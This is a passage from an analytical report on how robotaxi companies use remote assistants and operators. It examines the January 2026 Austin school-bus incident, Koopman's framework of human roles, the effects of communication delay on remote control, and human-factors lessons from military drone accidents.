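These conditions have not prevented crashes. Electrek (2026) counts three with a remote operator in control. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor aboard asked for support. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove up a curb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor in Austin asked for help with navigation, and the operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Neither car had passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. The third crash was in Houston. Tesla's report on it was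 the first of the company's 22 reports to the federal government on crashes involving its automated driving system to list the driver as "Remote."

In its filing on the barricade crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, Tesla states that the operator took over when the car had stopped. So the operator met the starting condition and stayed under the speed cap, but still hit the barricade. The cap usefully kept the impacts slow, but the software's other checks, if it made any, did not stop the cars from hitting a fence and a barricade.

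When Tesla wrote to Senator Markey on March 26, after both Austin crashes, it left out his question about crashes in which remote staff had played a part. The public learned of the remote operators' role in May, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

Waymo's cars began illegally passing stopped school buses in Austin in the fall of 2025, and at first the software was at fault. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles such as buses. A software release that August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus but drove on to clear the road because their software classified them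 as blocking the bus.

Waymo updated the whole fleet between November 5 and 17, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault, but no collisions. The school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directed NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it would comply.

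At 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms extended from the driver's side. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a turn lane but no divider, so traffic on both sides had to stop. The Waymo car approached in the left eastbound lane and was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

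The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another passenger vehicle passed in the right eastbound lane. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No." The car set off and passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

Markey's office reasonably treated the case as evidence against the companies' assurances. It also asked whether the assistant had a US driver's license and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of staff in the Philippines, a major theme of the senator's inquiry, does not explain the error. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to explain it, because the car had already stopped for the bus when it sent its question, and the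 arms were still out when it drove past.

The wording of the question may have contributed to the mistake. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. Two separate questions would have made the assistant consider the lights on their own and left investigators a clearer record of the error. The NTSB has not said why the assistant answered as they did. Its account was still preliminary in September 2026, with no finding of probable cause.

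The school bus passings continued after January 12. Audacy reported that the NTSB was examining another on March 25, as well as cases of Waymo vehicles driving past lowered railroad crossing arms. In November, NHTSA began reviewing 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 software update had worked. Most of the school bus incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, as St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*.

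NHTSA will also look for the causes of the later incidents. The number that involved a remote assistant matters a good deal, because the 2025 update kept cars from wrongly deciding on their own to stop waiting but could not protect against a person who wrongly told a car that it had nothing to wait for.

### Which answers a car can check

Zoox told Markey that its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo said only that its system is built to refuse unsafe *path* suggestions, a narrower claim that is much easier to believe.

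When a remote assistant suggests a path, the car can check it independently. Its sensors measure whether a cyclist, a wall or another car is in the way, and its software can wait or reject the path. But when a car requests help determining whether a bus's signals are active, its own reading is uncertain, so it relies on the reply. In Austin, the lane past the bus may have been clear, but driving down it was illegal because the bus's lights and stop arms required traffic to stop, and the assistant had just given the car a wrong answer about those signals.

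The same thing had happened in January 2024, when a remote assistant told a Waymo car in San Francisco that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car. There were no reports of injuries. Koopman uses the case to show that bad advice can produce dangerous driving, and Austin is a second example. Two cases don't show how often assistants make such mistakes, but they refute the claim that the car will always catch them.

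A car could do more to protect itself from a wrong factual answer if it kept its own estimate and weighed the reply against it. Suppose that the software puts the chance that a bus is signaling at 60%, and that assistants get this question wrong one time in 50. By Bayes' rule, after a "No" the chance that the bus is signaling is

(0.60 × 0.02) / (0.60 × 0.02 + 0.40 × 0.98) ≈ 3%.

If the software had started at 95%, the same "No" would lower its estimate only to about 28%, which is far too high for driving past a school bus. The sensible response would be to stay put and ask a second person.

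These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the software's. But the assistant sees the scene through the car's own cameras, so low sun that hides the flashing lights from the software may hide them from the assistant too. A "No" is therefore weaker evidence than in the calculation. The NTSB has not said how confident the Austin car was, only that it stopped when the drivers around it did not.

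A simpler safeguard would be to let one person's answer keep a car waiting but require two matching answers before it passes a vehicle that might be a school bus. This would take some staff time, and some cars would wait longer than necessary beside parked buses, but these drawbacks seem small compared with the harm a wrong "No" could cause.

The law requires traffic to stop for a school bus because children step out from in front of it, where a car's cameras and lasers cannot see them. Claims Journal describes an Austin case in which a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo's recall filing points out that a car passing a school bus still has all its sensors working to detect and avoid people, which probably prevents many collisions. But even a car that brakes promptly may hit a child. In a separate collision in Santa Monica in January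 2026, a Waymo car traveling at 17 mph braked and still hit a student, who reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street were ordinary passenger vehicles, which should also count in the software's favor. Until the reply arrived, the software had behaved better than the traffic around it. In this case, the person the company had added as a safeguard made the car less safe.

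The mix of path questions and factual questions may also be changing. Motional told Markey that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but only about 6% by early 2026, because its cars had become better at going around them. A car is best able to check a suggested path when the problem is an obstacle. If other companies' software improves in the same way, their staff will spend a growing share of their time on factual questions, where the car is least able to catch a mistake.

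### Advice or driving

Waymo maintains that its assistants give advice and do not control the car. Markey had compared remote assistants to aircraft dispatchers, the airline staff who plan and follow flights from the ground. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, who flew Navy fighters for a decade, rejected the comparison. Waymo argues that a dispatcher monitors a flight, plans its route around weather and oversees its mechanical condition for the whole journey, whereas an assistant answers one question in a few seconds and moves on to another car. Aurora, by contrast, likened its staff to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers.

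McNamara's comparison with flight dispatchers helps Waymo less than he suggests, though he is right about how long each job lasts and how much it covers. A remote assistant who is involved for only ten seconds may decide whether the light ahead is red, while a dispatcher who is responsible for a flight for hours does not make that kind of immediate judgment for the pilot.

Koopman argues that a remote worker who settles a driving question for a robotaxi is doing part of the driving, even without a steering wheel. Koopman's examples include reading a traffic signal, interpreting the gestures of someone directing traffic, judging whether a shape is a person or a trick of the light, and deciding whether a car may cross into the opposing lane to get around an obstruction. A human driver makes all these judgments and would be responsible for getting them wrong.

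The definitions that the companies use give Koopman some support. They come from SAE International, an engineering society, which calls the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic the dynamic driving task. That task includes noticing and classifying objects as well as steering and braking. A robotaxi is supposed to perform the whole task itself, and SAE defines remote driving as performing "part or all" of it from a distance.

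*Taxonomy on Remote Human Input Systems* (2021) described this difficulty years before the Austin case. It argued that, under SAE's terms, a remote assistant cannot classify an object for the car, because classification belongs to the driving task. The paper stated that systems whose staff provide information about the surroundings had no clear category, and grouped them with highly automated vehicles for lack of a better one. On a strict reading, then, the assistant who told the Waymo car that there was no active school bus was performing a small part of the driving task, which SAE would call remote driving.

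Waymo could answer that the assistant supplies one piece of evidence and the automated system makes the classification. It could also cite a 2025 audit by the certification company TÜV SÜD, which found that its practices followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. That guidance, from a consortium of automated vehicle companies, states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as the driving task. Koopman objects that this describes how companies would like the work to be, and that deciding what a traffic light shows is safety-critical regardless of the guidance.

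Koopman's objection in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* is that a person shares responsibility for the result if their answer can change what the car does, and that the company had no reason to ask if the answer could never change anything. The argument overlooks a possible design in which an answer can only make the car more cautious, so an assistant could affect the car's behavior but could not lead it into danger. Waymo's system in Austin did not have this limit, since a one-word answer released a stopped car.

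The evidence so far supports Koopman's position on factual questions more than Waymo's, but Waymo has a reasonable case about suggested paths. Waymo is also right that its assistants are not drivers in the ordinary sense, since someone in Manila is not steering a car through Phoenix. The label "driver" matters mostly because companies, regulators and courts attach duties to it. Koopman would put the main responsibility on the manufacturer, including when the car accepts a bad answer from an assistant, and warns against blaming poorly paid assistants for a badly designed system.

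### Koopman's six roles

Koopman now thinks that asking whether remote staff are drivers or assistants is the wrong question. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, Koopman proposes that standards bodies start instead from six roles that people play around an automated machine. A person can fill any of these roles from inside the vehicle, nearby or at a distance, and one person may fill several.

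| Role | What the person does | Examples from robotaxi services |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Continuously controls at least one part of the vehicle's motion | Tesla's remote staff when they drive a stuck car |
| Supervisor | Watches the system and must step in without being asked | A safety monitor aboard a test car |
| Decider | Answers a specific question or approves a plan when the system asks | The Waymo assistant in the Austin case; Motional and May Mobility staff who approve plans |
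| Responder | Deals with a situation that the system was not built to handle | Waymo's Event Response Team; roadside crews |
| Standby | Waits, alert and ready to take one of the other roles | Assistants in Waymo's pool or watching Tesla's queue |
| Maintainer | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Depot mechanics; Tesla's remote staff when they reboot a system |

This scheme has the advantage of describing a particular act, whereas a job title covers everything someone does in a shift. In Koopman's terms, most of what companies call remote assistance is deciding. A decider does not have to watch the car between requests, so Waymo is right about continuous monitoring, but a decider must still take proper care over each answer.

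Whether a remote assistant is deciding or responding depends on the car's request. The assistant decides when the car requests permission for a specific action, such as crossing a line to pass a parked truck. If the car has no action to propose, the assistant has to respond by working out what has happened and devising a solution, which usually takes more time and skill. The same assistant might do both in one morning. At Waymo, suggesting a path could be either, depending on whether the car has already narrowed the options.

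After the Santa Monica collision, a Waymo assistant, also in Novi, called 911 and later sent the car directions to move to the curb. Both are a responder's tasks, unlike answering a yes-or-no question about a bus. As the Cruise case shows, moving a car after it has hit someone is among the most dangerous things remote staff can authorize. Yet Waymo told Markey that its cars will pull over after a collision with or without a human's confirmation. In Santa Monica the car stopped in its lane almost at once, and the assistant had time to call 911 before it moved to the curb. A company that wants a responder to prevent another dragging has to make the car wait until the responder has checked underneath and around it.

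Tesla's short nudge and Waymo's 2 mph creep fall between roles. They let a person command the car to move but not steer it continuously, which would make that person an operator. These tools probably belong with incident response, though the person using them needs some of what a driver needs, especially a current view of the few feet in front of the bumper.

Tesla's crashes in Austin show how responsibility can become unclear when several people or systems can affect what a car does. In July 2025, the automated system failed to move the car, the monitor aboard asked for help, and a remote operator took control. All three could affect what happened next, and the car still hit a fence. Reaper crews have written rules for who is in command during a handover. Tesla told Markey when a remote operator may take control, but not what the person in the car should do after that.

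Robotaxi companies mostly don't use their remote staff as supervisors, the role closest to a Reaper crew's. Zoox says its remote staff monitor the fleet, but like Waymo's, they wait for an individual car to request help, so the software alone decides when to ask. In the school bus passings that led to the 2025 recall, the software had determined that the cars should drive on, and Waymo's engineers identified the cause weeks later by analyzing the fleet's records.

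## Setting limits on communication delay

When a robotaxi requests help, its remote assistant sees a slightly delayed picture, and the reply takes more time to reach the car. Crews who fly drones by satellite have the same problem. How much delay operators can tolerate depends mainly on what they are sending, because a steering correction can be out of date within half a second, while advice to avoid a closed street may remain valid for hours.

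### The parts of delay

Suppose a remote driver sees a pedestrian step off the curb and brakes. Seven stages have to finish before the car slows down.

| Stage | What takes the time |
|---|---|
| Sensing | The camera captures its next frame, up to 33 milliseconds later at 30 frames per second |
| Video encoding | A computer in the car compresses the images |
| Network | The images cross the cellular network and the internet |
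| Display | The operator's computer decompresses the images and draws them |
| Human reaction | The operator notices, decides and moves, which can take a second or more if the event is unexpected |
| Return command | The command crosses the same networks in the other direction |
| Execution | The brakes or steering respond |

Engineers measure delay over different parts of this chain. "Glass-to-glass" delay runs from the camera lens to the operator's screen. Round-trip network time covers a message going out and back, excluding delays from the camera and the operator. *Motion-to-Motion Latency Measurement Framework for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2025) deals with a third measure, the time between the operator turning the steering wheel and the car's steering moving. Accurate delay figures for the same car can therefore differ several-fold, depending on which measure is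 used.

In about 250 seconds of recorded driving, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that the combined delay of the network and the steering system was generally low but could reach 750 milliseconds. In the last stage, how the car follows a command depends largely on its own control system and steering, so a faster phone network would not reduce the delay from a slow steering motor.

Encoding takes time but saves more time on the network. In *FleetAgent*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed messages of different sizes over public 5G. Raw camera images of about 25 megabytes took 800 to 1,000 milliseconds, while a 40-kilobyte message listing lanes, detected objects and the car's planned path took 80 to 200. But the short message contains only what the car's software has already recognized, so an assistant who received nothing else could not have noticed the flashing lights on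 the Austin school bus.

### Why a delayed operator overcorrects

Suppose a remote driver steers in proportion to the error on the screen. If the car looks one meter off center, the driver moves it back at one meter per second. With no communication delay, the car eases into the middle of the lane.

With a total delay of two seconds, a car that starts one meter left of center still appears there for two seconds after the driver begins correcting, so the driver keeps correcting. At the end of those two seconds, the car is one meter right of center and still moving right. It reaches 1.5 meters right of center before it turns back, then swings to about 2.1 meters left of center. The driver's corrections increase the error, even though each one is a sensible response to the picture on the screen.

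In symbols, let *x* be the car's offset, *k* the strength of the correction and *τ* the total delay, including the driver's reaction:

x′(t) = −k · x(t − τ)

The car returns without overshooting only if *kτ* is no more than about 0.37 (1/e). Above that it swings from side to side, and above about 1.57 (π/2) the swings grow. In the example, *kτ* is 2, so the swings grow. With a delay of 0.25 seconds, *kτ* would be 0.25 and the same driver would not overshoot. With a delay of two seconds, the driver could avoid overshooting by correcting about five times more gently, but the car would take much longer to return to the center of its lane.

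Real drivers do better than this equation because they anticipate, but a real car also takes time to change direction, which makes the task harder. Experienced pilots clearly show the basic effect. In *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat*, Thirtyacre had 29 fighter pilots fly 348 simulated dogfights with six levels of round-trip delay, including none. At the lower delays, pilots rolled too far or not far enough when trying to point the aircraft's lift in the direction they wanted. As delay increased, they often pointed it the opposite way. At delays of 0.75 seconds or more, their airspeed also varied widely because the throttle and speed brakes responded late too.

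Thirtyacre scored each pilot's position from −1, directly in front of the enemy, to 1, directly behind. In fights that began at high speed, a delay of 1.25 seconds lowered the score by about 0.4 points, but scores at delays of 0.5, 0.75 and 1 second did not differ significantly. In slow fights, scores fell steadily as the delay grew. Pilots could still win at the longest delay, partly because their simulated aircraft was better than the enemy's, which helped them recover from bad positions.

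People who notice a delay often change their method. In the early 1960s, Sheridan and William Ferrell studied people working a remote manipulator arm with delays of up to about three seconds. Their subjects learned to make a small movement, stop, wait to see the result, and move again. This method is slow but stable. It would work for freeing a stopped car but not for landing a drone, because a pilot about to touch down can't stop and wait.

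### Landing a drone from Nevada

Conventional communication satellites orbit about 36,000 kilometers up, so a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and come back down. Ground networks and processing add to this delay. Thirtyacre gives a one-way delay of 0.25 to 1 second for drones flown beyond line of sight. A pilot who moves the stick therefore waits between half a second and two seconds to see the result.

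Cummings puts the delay at about two seconds, which matches the slow end of that range if counted as a round trip. She says the Air Force tried to control overseas drone landings from Nevada, had accidents because of the delay, and gave the job to crews near the runway. An aircraft descending at 500 feet per minute drops about 17 feet in two seconds. If the pilot raises the nose on seeing the aircraft 17 feet above the runway, the command takes effect as the wheels hit the ground.

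Crews in the region flew the Predators sent to Bosnia in 1995. When crews farther away began flying missions by satellite around 2001, others stayed near the runway for take-off and landing, so this arrangement probably wasn't simply a fix for a failed experiment with remote landing. For most of the Predator's and Reaper's history, the Air Force did not use the satellite link for manual landings. It has since resumed landing from a distance, but only by having the aircraft land itself. The aircraft makes the fast corrections, and the pilot gives only commands that can tolerate a two-second delay.

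Cummings also states that the drones' accident rate was 16 times that of fighter jets. This multiple is hard to interpret because it is unclear which accident count it comes from. The Air Force normally counts "Class A" mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. These are accidents that kill or permanently disable someone, destroy an aircraft, or cause damage above a set cost. In Pentagon figures from the early 2000s, the rate was about 32 for the Predator drone and about 3 for the F-16 fighter, a ratio nearer to 10. A different year or mix of aircraft could well produce 16.

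Neither ratio isolates the effect of delay. A Class A rate includes engine failures and mistakes made far from any runway, and the Predator was a cheap, single-engine aircraft that the Air Force had rushed into service. The figures support Cummings's broader point that early drones crashed much more often than fighters. Showing that delay was the reason would require the number of landings crews attempted by satellite and by direct radio, and the number of accidents in each group.

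### Experiments on remote driving

Markey's office warns that a delay of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Its source is a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, *Teleoperation: The Holy Grail to Solve Problems of Automated Driving? Sure, but Latency Matters*. In the study, 28 people drove several scenarios with different delays. They already drove worse at about 300 milliseconds, and delay also reduced their confidence in remote driving. Variable delay did not consistently make their driving worse.

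The study is good evidence that even a delay that seems negligible can affect steering. It doesn't show that 300 milliseconds separates safe delays from dangerous ones. People who steer less accurately in a simulator may still have plenty of room, and at high speed a shorter delay might be too long.

Other researchers have found variable delay more troublesome than Neumeier did. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) draws on earlier experiments to argue that remote drivers cope better with a small, steady delay than with one that changes a lot. This makes sense, because a driver can learn how far ahead to steer only if the delay stays about the same. The findings may differ because the delay varied more in some experiments than in others.

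More recent work uses real vehicles but rarely varies the delay under controlled conditions. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 occasions in Las Vegas when a safety driver in the car intervened because of the remote driver's performance. The study lists delay among the problems, along with the loss of physical feedback, since a remote driver cannot feel the car move and has to rely on sight. The evidence is more realistic than a simulator's because the cars were on city streets with real traffic. But several problems were present at once, so nobody can tell how many of the interventions a faster link would have prevented.

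*Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) varied delay systematically, but on a testbed where software kept the vehicle in its lane using camera images. Performance declined unevenly as delay grew, so assuming a linear trend from a few measurements could be misleading. The results cannot be used to set a limit for human drivers, who anticipate and tire in ways that a lane-keeping program does not.

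*5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* proposed a speed limit of 20 kilometers per hour, about 12 mph, below which it considered its system safe. At that speed a car travels 4.2 meters in 750 milliseconds. The study based this judgment on recorded steering data and did not test whether drivers could avoid obstacles. The limit is close to Tesla's 10 mph cap on remote driving. Such caps help because a slower car travels less far before a delayed command takes effect. A car at 10 mph with a delay of 750 milliseconds travels as far in that time as a car at 30 mph with a delay of 250 milliseconds.

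Designers can also hide part of the delay. Carnegie Mellon's *Long Distance Teleoperation* describes a display for uncrewed ground vehicles that calculates the vehicle's current position from its last known position, its speed and the current lag. The operator steers using this calculated position in a 3D scene instead of watching delayed video. The method should work well on empty ground, where the vehicle is the only thing moving. On a city street, it would still show the car's position fairly accurately, but it could easily show pedestrians in the wrong place.

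### What the robotaxi companies report

Senator Markey asked for the average and worst-case delay at each remote center. The companies reported the following values in their letters and later correspondence with his office. The values cover transmission time but not the time people take to answer.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centers | 150 ms (median) | Not published |
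| Waymo, centers abroad | 250 ms (median) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms from vehicle to center (usual range) | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from car to center, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The rows are not directly comparable because the companies report different measures. Waymo gives medians, so half of its messages take longer by an unknown amount. Zoox's 333 milliseconds is a worst case, so its typical delay could be lower than the other companies'. Motional's two figures probably differ because video is much larger than a reply, and together they make a round trip of 380 milliseconds. If Waymo's delay is about the same in both directions, its round trips take roughly 300 milliseconds for US staff and 500 for staff abroad.

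At 30 mph, a car covers 13.4 meters per second. It travels 2 meters in 150 milliseconds, 3.4 meters in 250 and 6.7 meters in 500. In two seconds, the round-trip delay on a slow satellite link, it travels 27 meters, enough to cross most intersections.

These distances would be alarming for a company that drove its cars remotely in traffic. Waymo told Markey that it has never done so, because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than remote advice is. Tesla does allow remote driving, so its delay matters most, but it gave no figure. At Tesla's 10 mph limit, a car moves 2.2 meters in half a second, enough to reach a fence or barricade that looked a safe distance away. No public evidence shows that delay contributed to Tesla's crashes in Austin, but nobody outside the company can rule it out without Tesla's figures.

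Markey's office blames physical distance for Waymo's slower link to its staff abroad. Waymo replies that the route through the network matters more, noting that its US centers are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Light in optical fiber travels about 200,000 kilometers per second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, which would be hard to notice. But California is roughly 11,000 kilometers from the Philippines, which adds at least 55 milliseconds. Distance alone explains at least half of Waymo's 100-millisecond gap, and improving the network can't remove that part.

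Waymo also says it designed collision alerts to reach operators in about 100 milliseconds. This design target is shorter than the median delay for either group of centers. A regulator setting a limit should instead ask for the delay within which 99% of messages arrive, measured in service for each center and each direction. The median can be low even when one message in a hundred arrives several seconds late.

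### When the human takes longer than the network

In remote assistance, transmission is usually a small part of the answer time, which runs from the vehicle's request to the arrival of the human's answer. Answer time also includes finding a free assistant and the time that person takes to understand the scene, decide and enter a reply. Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" covers this whole period.

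According to Axios, Cummings argues that it would help to have Waymo's assistants closer than the Philippines. Moving the work to Arizona or Michigan would cut transmission time by about 100 milliseconds each way. The total saving of 200 milliseconds would shorten a hypothetical five-second response by 4%. A clearer question on the assistant's screen could easily save more. Delay is therefore a weak reason to prefer US staff, though there may be other reasons, such as familiarity with local road rules.

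Waymo does not use remote assistants to avoid collisions, and nobody could do so with an answer time of several seconds. The companies are right that Markey's office misdescribes the job when it pictures a car suddenly in danger, with every millisecond of delay counting. The danger in remote assistance is that the street may change before a careful answer arrives. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 meters per second moves 35 centimeters in 250 milliseconds, but 7 meters, about two traffic lanes, in five seconds.

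Answer time can also grow when many cars request help at once, even if the network is working normally. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars drove through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals but sometimes requested confirmation first. Waymo, quoted in The Verge's *Waymo explains Saturday's self-driving shutdown in San Francisco*, said that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow responses then added to congestion. The median transmission delay could have been 150 milliseconds all day while cars waited far longer for a person to respond.

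What a car does while it waits for help therefore matters as much as how long it waits. Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that cars appeared to have stopped in intersections and active lanes, and recalled writing earlier that it was not known what Waymo's system does while it waits. Waymo later wrote to Markey that the system stays in control and keeps making decisions. Aurora's requirement that a truck stay safe even if nobody answers is a better limit than any number of milliseconds, provided that the company tests it with late answers as well as with no answer.

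Companies could publish much more about answer time without taking new measurements. Waymo already records its assistants' handling time, and Motional records how long its assistants take to connect and to resolve a request. An average reported only as "seconds" could mean two seconds or twenty, and those delays carry quite different risks at a changing traffic light.

### The light that had turned red

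Cummings illustrates the danger with a Waymo case. According to Axios, a remote operator told a car to turn left when the light looked yellow in the video feed but had already turned red.

This may be the January 2024 incident in San Francisco in which a moped rider fell. The earliest public record is Waymo's report to NHTSA, first submitted on January 14. According to the updated version that Platform Aeronaut reproduces, the car had stopped at an intersection and then "started to proceed forward while facing a red traffic light". It braked when it detected the moped, and the two did not touch.

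The report mentions no remote operator, yellow light or left turn. Koopman's account of the operator's mistake, which relies on a Forbes article, does not mention delay either. The public record supports the claim that an operator gave a wrong command at a red light, but it does not confirm that the operator saw yellow, or even that Cummings and Koopman are describing the same event. An operator could have given the same command by misreading a light that had been red all along.

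If Cummings's version is correct, the time the operator took to answer is more likely to be the cause than network delay. If a yellow light lasts four seconds and an assistant sees it at a random moment, an answer that takes effect half a second after the camera captured the image will come after the light has turned red in about one case in eight. With a three-second delay, this happens in three cases out of four. Eliminating network delay would remove only a small part of that risk.

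### Expiry times and fresh checks

A remote assistant's answer describes the scene at the moment the camera captured it, and may no longer be true when the car moves. Designers can give each answer an expiry time, after which the car discards it. The clock should start when the camera takes the picture, because starting it when the assistant presses the button would leave out the time the assistant spent looking and thinking.

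The right expiry time for a fact depends on how quickly it can change. Cones that close a lane will probably still be there in a minute, but a gap in traffic may last two seconds. No expiry time is short enough for a yellow light, because it may turn red immediately after the picture is taken, so the car also has to check the light again before it enters the intersection.

Companies reply that their cars already do this. Waymo's system keeps checking suggestions while it drives and should respond if the surroundings change. Motional says its system checks the surroundings when it acts on guidance, and Zoox says its cars will reject unsafe guidance even when it is based on old video. These are sensible protections against hitting a cyclist who enters a suggested path, and Waymo's video shows one working. May Mobility also describes something like an expiry time. However, its letter lists the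 block on "expired or unauthorized commands" under cybersecurity, so the purpose may be to stop an attacker from resending an old command.

Rechecking helps much less when the car could not read the signal in the first place, as with the school bus in Austin. It would be better for the car to ask about something that will not change while it waits, such as which of several signals governs its lane. The assistant could then take five seconds to answer, and the car would read the color itself at the last moment. If the car cannot read the color, it could compare the current image of the signal with the one the assistant saw and reject the answer if anything has changed. Comparing the images is often easier than working out what the signal means. If the car can do neither, it should stay where it is safe to wait and ask again.

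## Designing the workstation and training the operator

Even with a fast link, an operator can misread the screen or move the wrong lever. Early military drone crews made both mistakes often enough for investigators to look for patterns. Williams (2004) reviewed the crews' accidents for the Federal Aviation Administration in *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*. Engineers still quote the percentages from that review, which are easy to misinterpret.

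### What the accident percentages mean

Williams collected accident records from the Army and Navy safety centers and from the website of the Air Force's legal branch, the Judge Advocate General's Corps. Williams then identified every accident that involved human factors, which included crew mistakes as well as displays, alarms and procedures that made mistakes likely, and sorted these accidents by type of problem.

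| Aircraft | Accidents | With human factors | Alerts | Displays | Procedures | Take-off or landing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunter (Army) | 32 | 15 (47%) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Shadow (Army) | 24 | 5 (21%) | 2 | 2 | 2 | None |
| Pioneer (Navy and Marines) | 239 | 68 (28%) | Not sorted | Not sorted | 9 | 53 |
| Predator (Air Force) | 12 | 8 (67%) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Global Hawk (Air Force) | 3 | 1 (33%) | Not sorted | Not sorted | Not sorted | Not sorted |

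Williams gives each problem type as a percentage of the human-factors accidents. The Shadow had five of these, and two involved alerts, so the figure for alerts is 40%. Cummings's percentages for interface problems match the sum of Williams's alert and display figures, which is 80% for the Shadow. That is at most four of all 24 Shadow accidents, or 17%, and it may be fewer because Williams could put one accident under several headings. For the Global Hawk, 100% means one accident, the one in which the mission plan contained an absurd taxi speed.

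The data also differ between services. Williams had records of only the most serious Air Force accidents, but the Army and Navy lists included lesser ones. Many Navy entries were a sentence long, too short to reveal a bad display.

The individual cases are more useful than the percentages. After one Shadow was damaged on landing, its crew sent a command to stop the engine, but the broken antenna never received it. The crew then took control of a second Shadow as it came in to land. The old command was still unacknowledged, so the ground station's software sent it to the new aircraft, which crashed. Nothing on the screen clearly showed that the command was pending.

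Predator pilots had to work through four menus to turn off the autopilot, which took about seven seconds, and the stick did nothing until they finished. Their main flight display did not show whether the autopilot was on. Such a design makes mode confusion more likely, where an operator is mistaken about what the automation is doing or which controls are active. One Predator pilot accidentally ran a program that erased the aircraft's memory in flight.

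In *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2006), Anthony Tvaryanas and colleagues analyzed a larger set of 221 US military drone mishaps from 1994 to 2003. They found human factors on the operating side in about 60% of them. The share was about 79% in the Air Force, 62% in the Navy and Marines, and 39% in the Army. Like Williams, they found that the Air Force had the highest share, and that poor displays and badly designed automation contributed to its accidents. These findings are not fully independent, because both studies drew on the services' own records for overlapping years. The two studies differ on the Navy, perhaps because Williams had so little detail to work from.

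Robert Nullmeyer, a psychologist working with the Air Force Research Laboratory, also studied Predator accidents. FlightGlobal reports that he and his colleagues blamed mechanical failure for 12 of 15 accidents from 1997 to 2003, and human factors for 12 of 15 from 2004 to 2006. Williams had found human factors in two thirds of the Predator accidents between late 1999 and 2003, which must be largely the same crashes as in Nullmeyer's first period. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Williams counted every contributing factor, while Nullmeyer's group looked for the main cause. If an engine failed and the crew then mishandled the emergency, Williams could list the accident under human factors and Nullmeyer's group could list it under mechanical failure.

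Human error's share could have grown because engines became more reliable, even if crews were getting no worse. Nullmeyer's account of the errors is more informative. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews lacked skills and knowledge, fixed their attention on one thing, and coordinated poorly. A better screen might help with the fixed attention, but crews also need to practice together.

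### How a camera control stopped an engine

On the evening of April 24, 2006, a Predator B (the civilian name for the Reaper) took off from Sierra Vista, Arizona, to patrol the border for US Customs and Border Protection. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the Border Patrol agent who operated the camera. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that each console had a "condition lever" whose function depended on which console controlled the aircraft.

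| Lever position | On the flying console | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. If the pilot transferred control to the camera console without first moving the lever, the engine would stop. The only safeguard was a checklist step requiring the pilot to match the levers on both consoles before switching.

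The console used to fly the aircraft had failed to connect before take-off. A technician swapped the processor cards between the consoles because there were hardly any spare parts. *Aviation Accident Summary CHI06MA121*, which reproduces the NTSB's findings, lists nine console lockups in three months, including two on the day of the flight. Staff had come to treat lockups as routine and cleared them by restarting the system.

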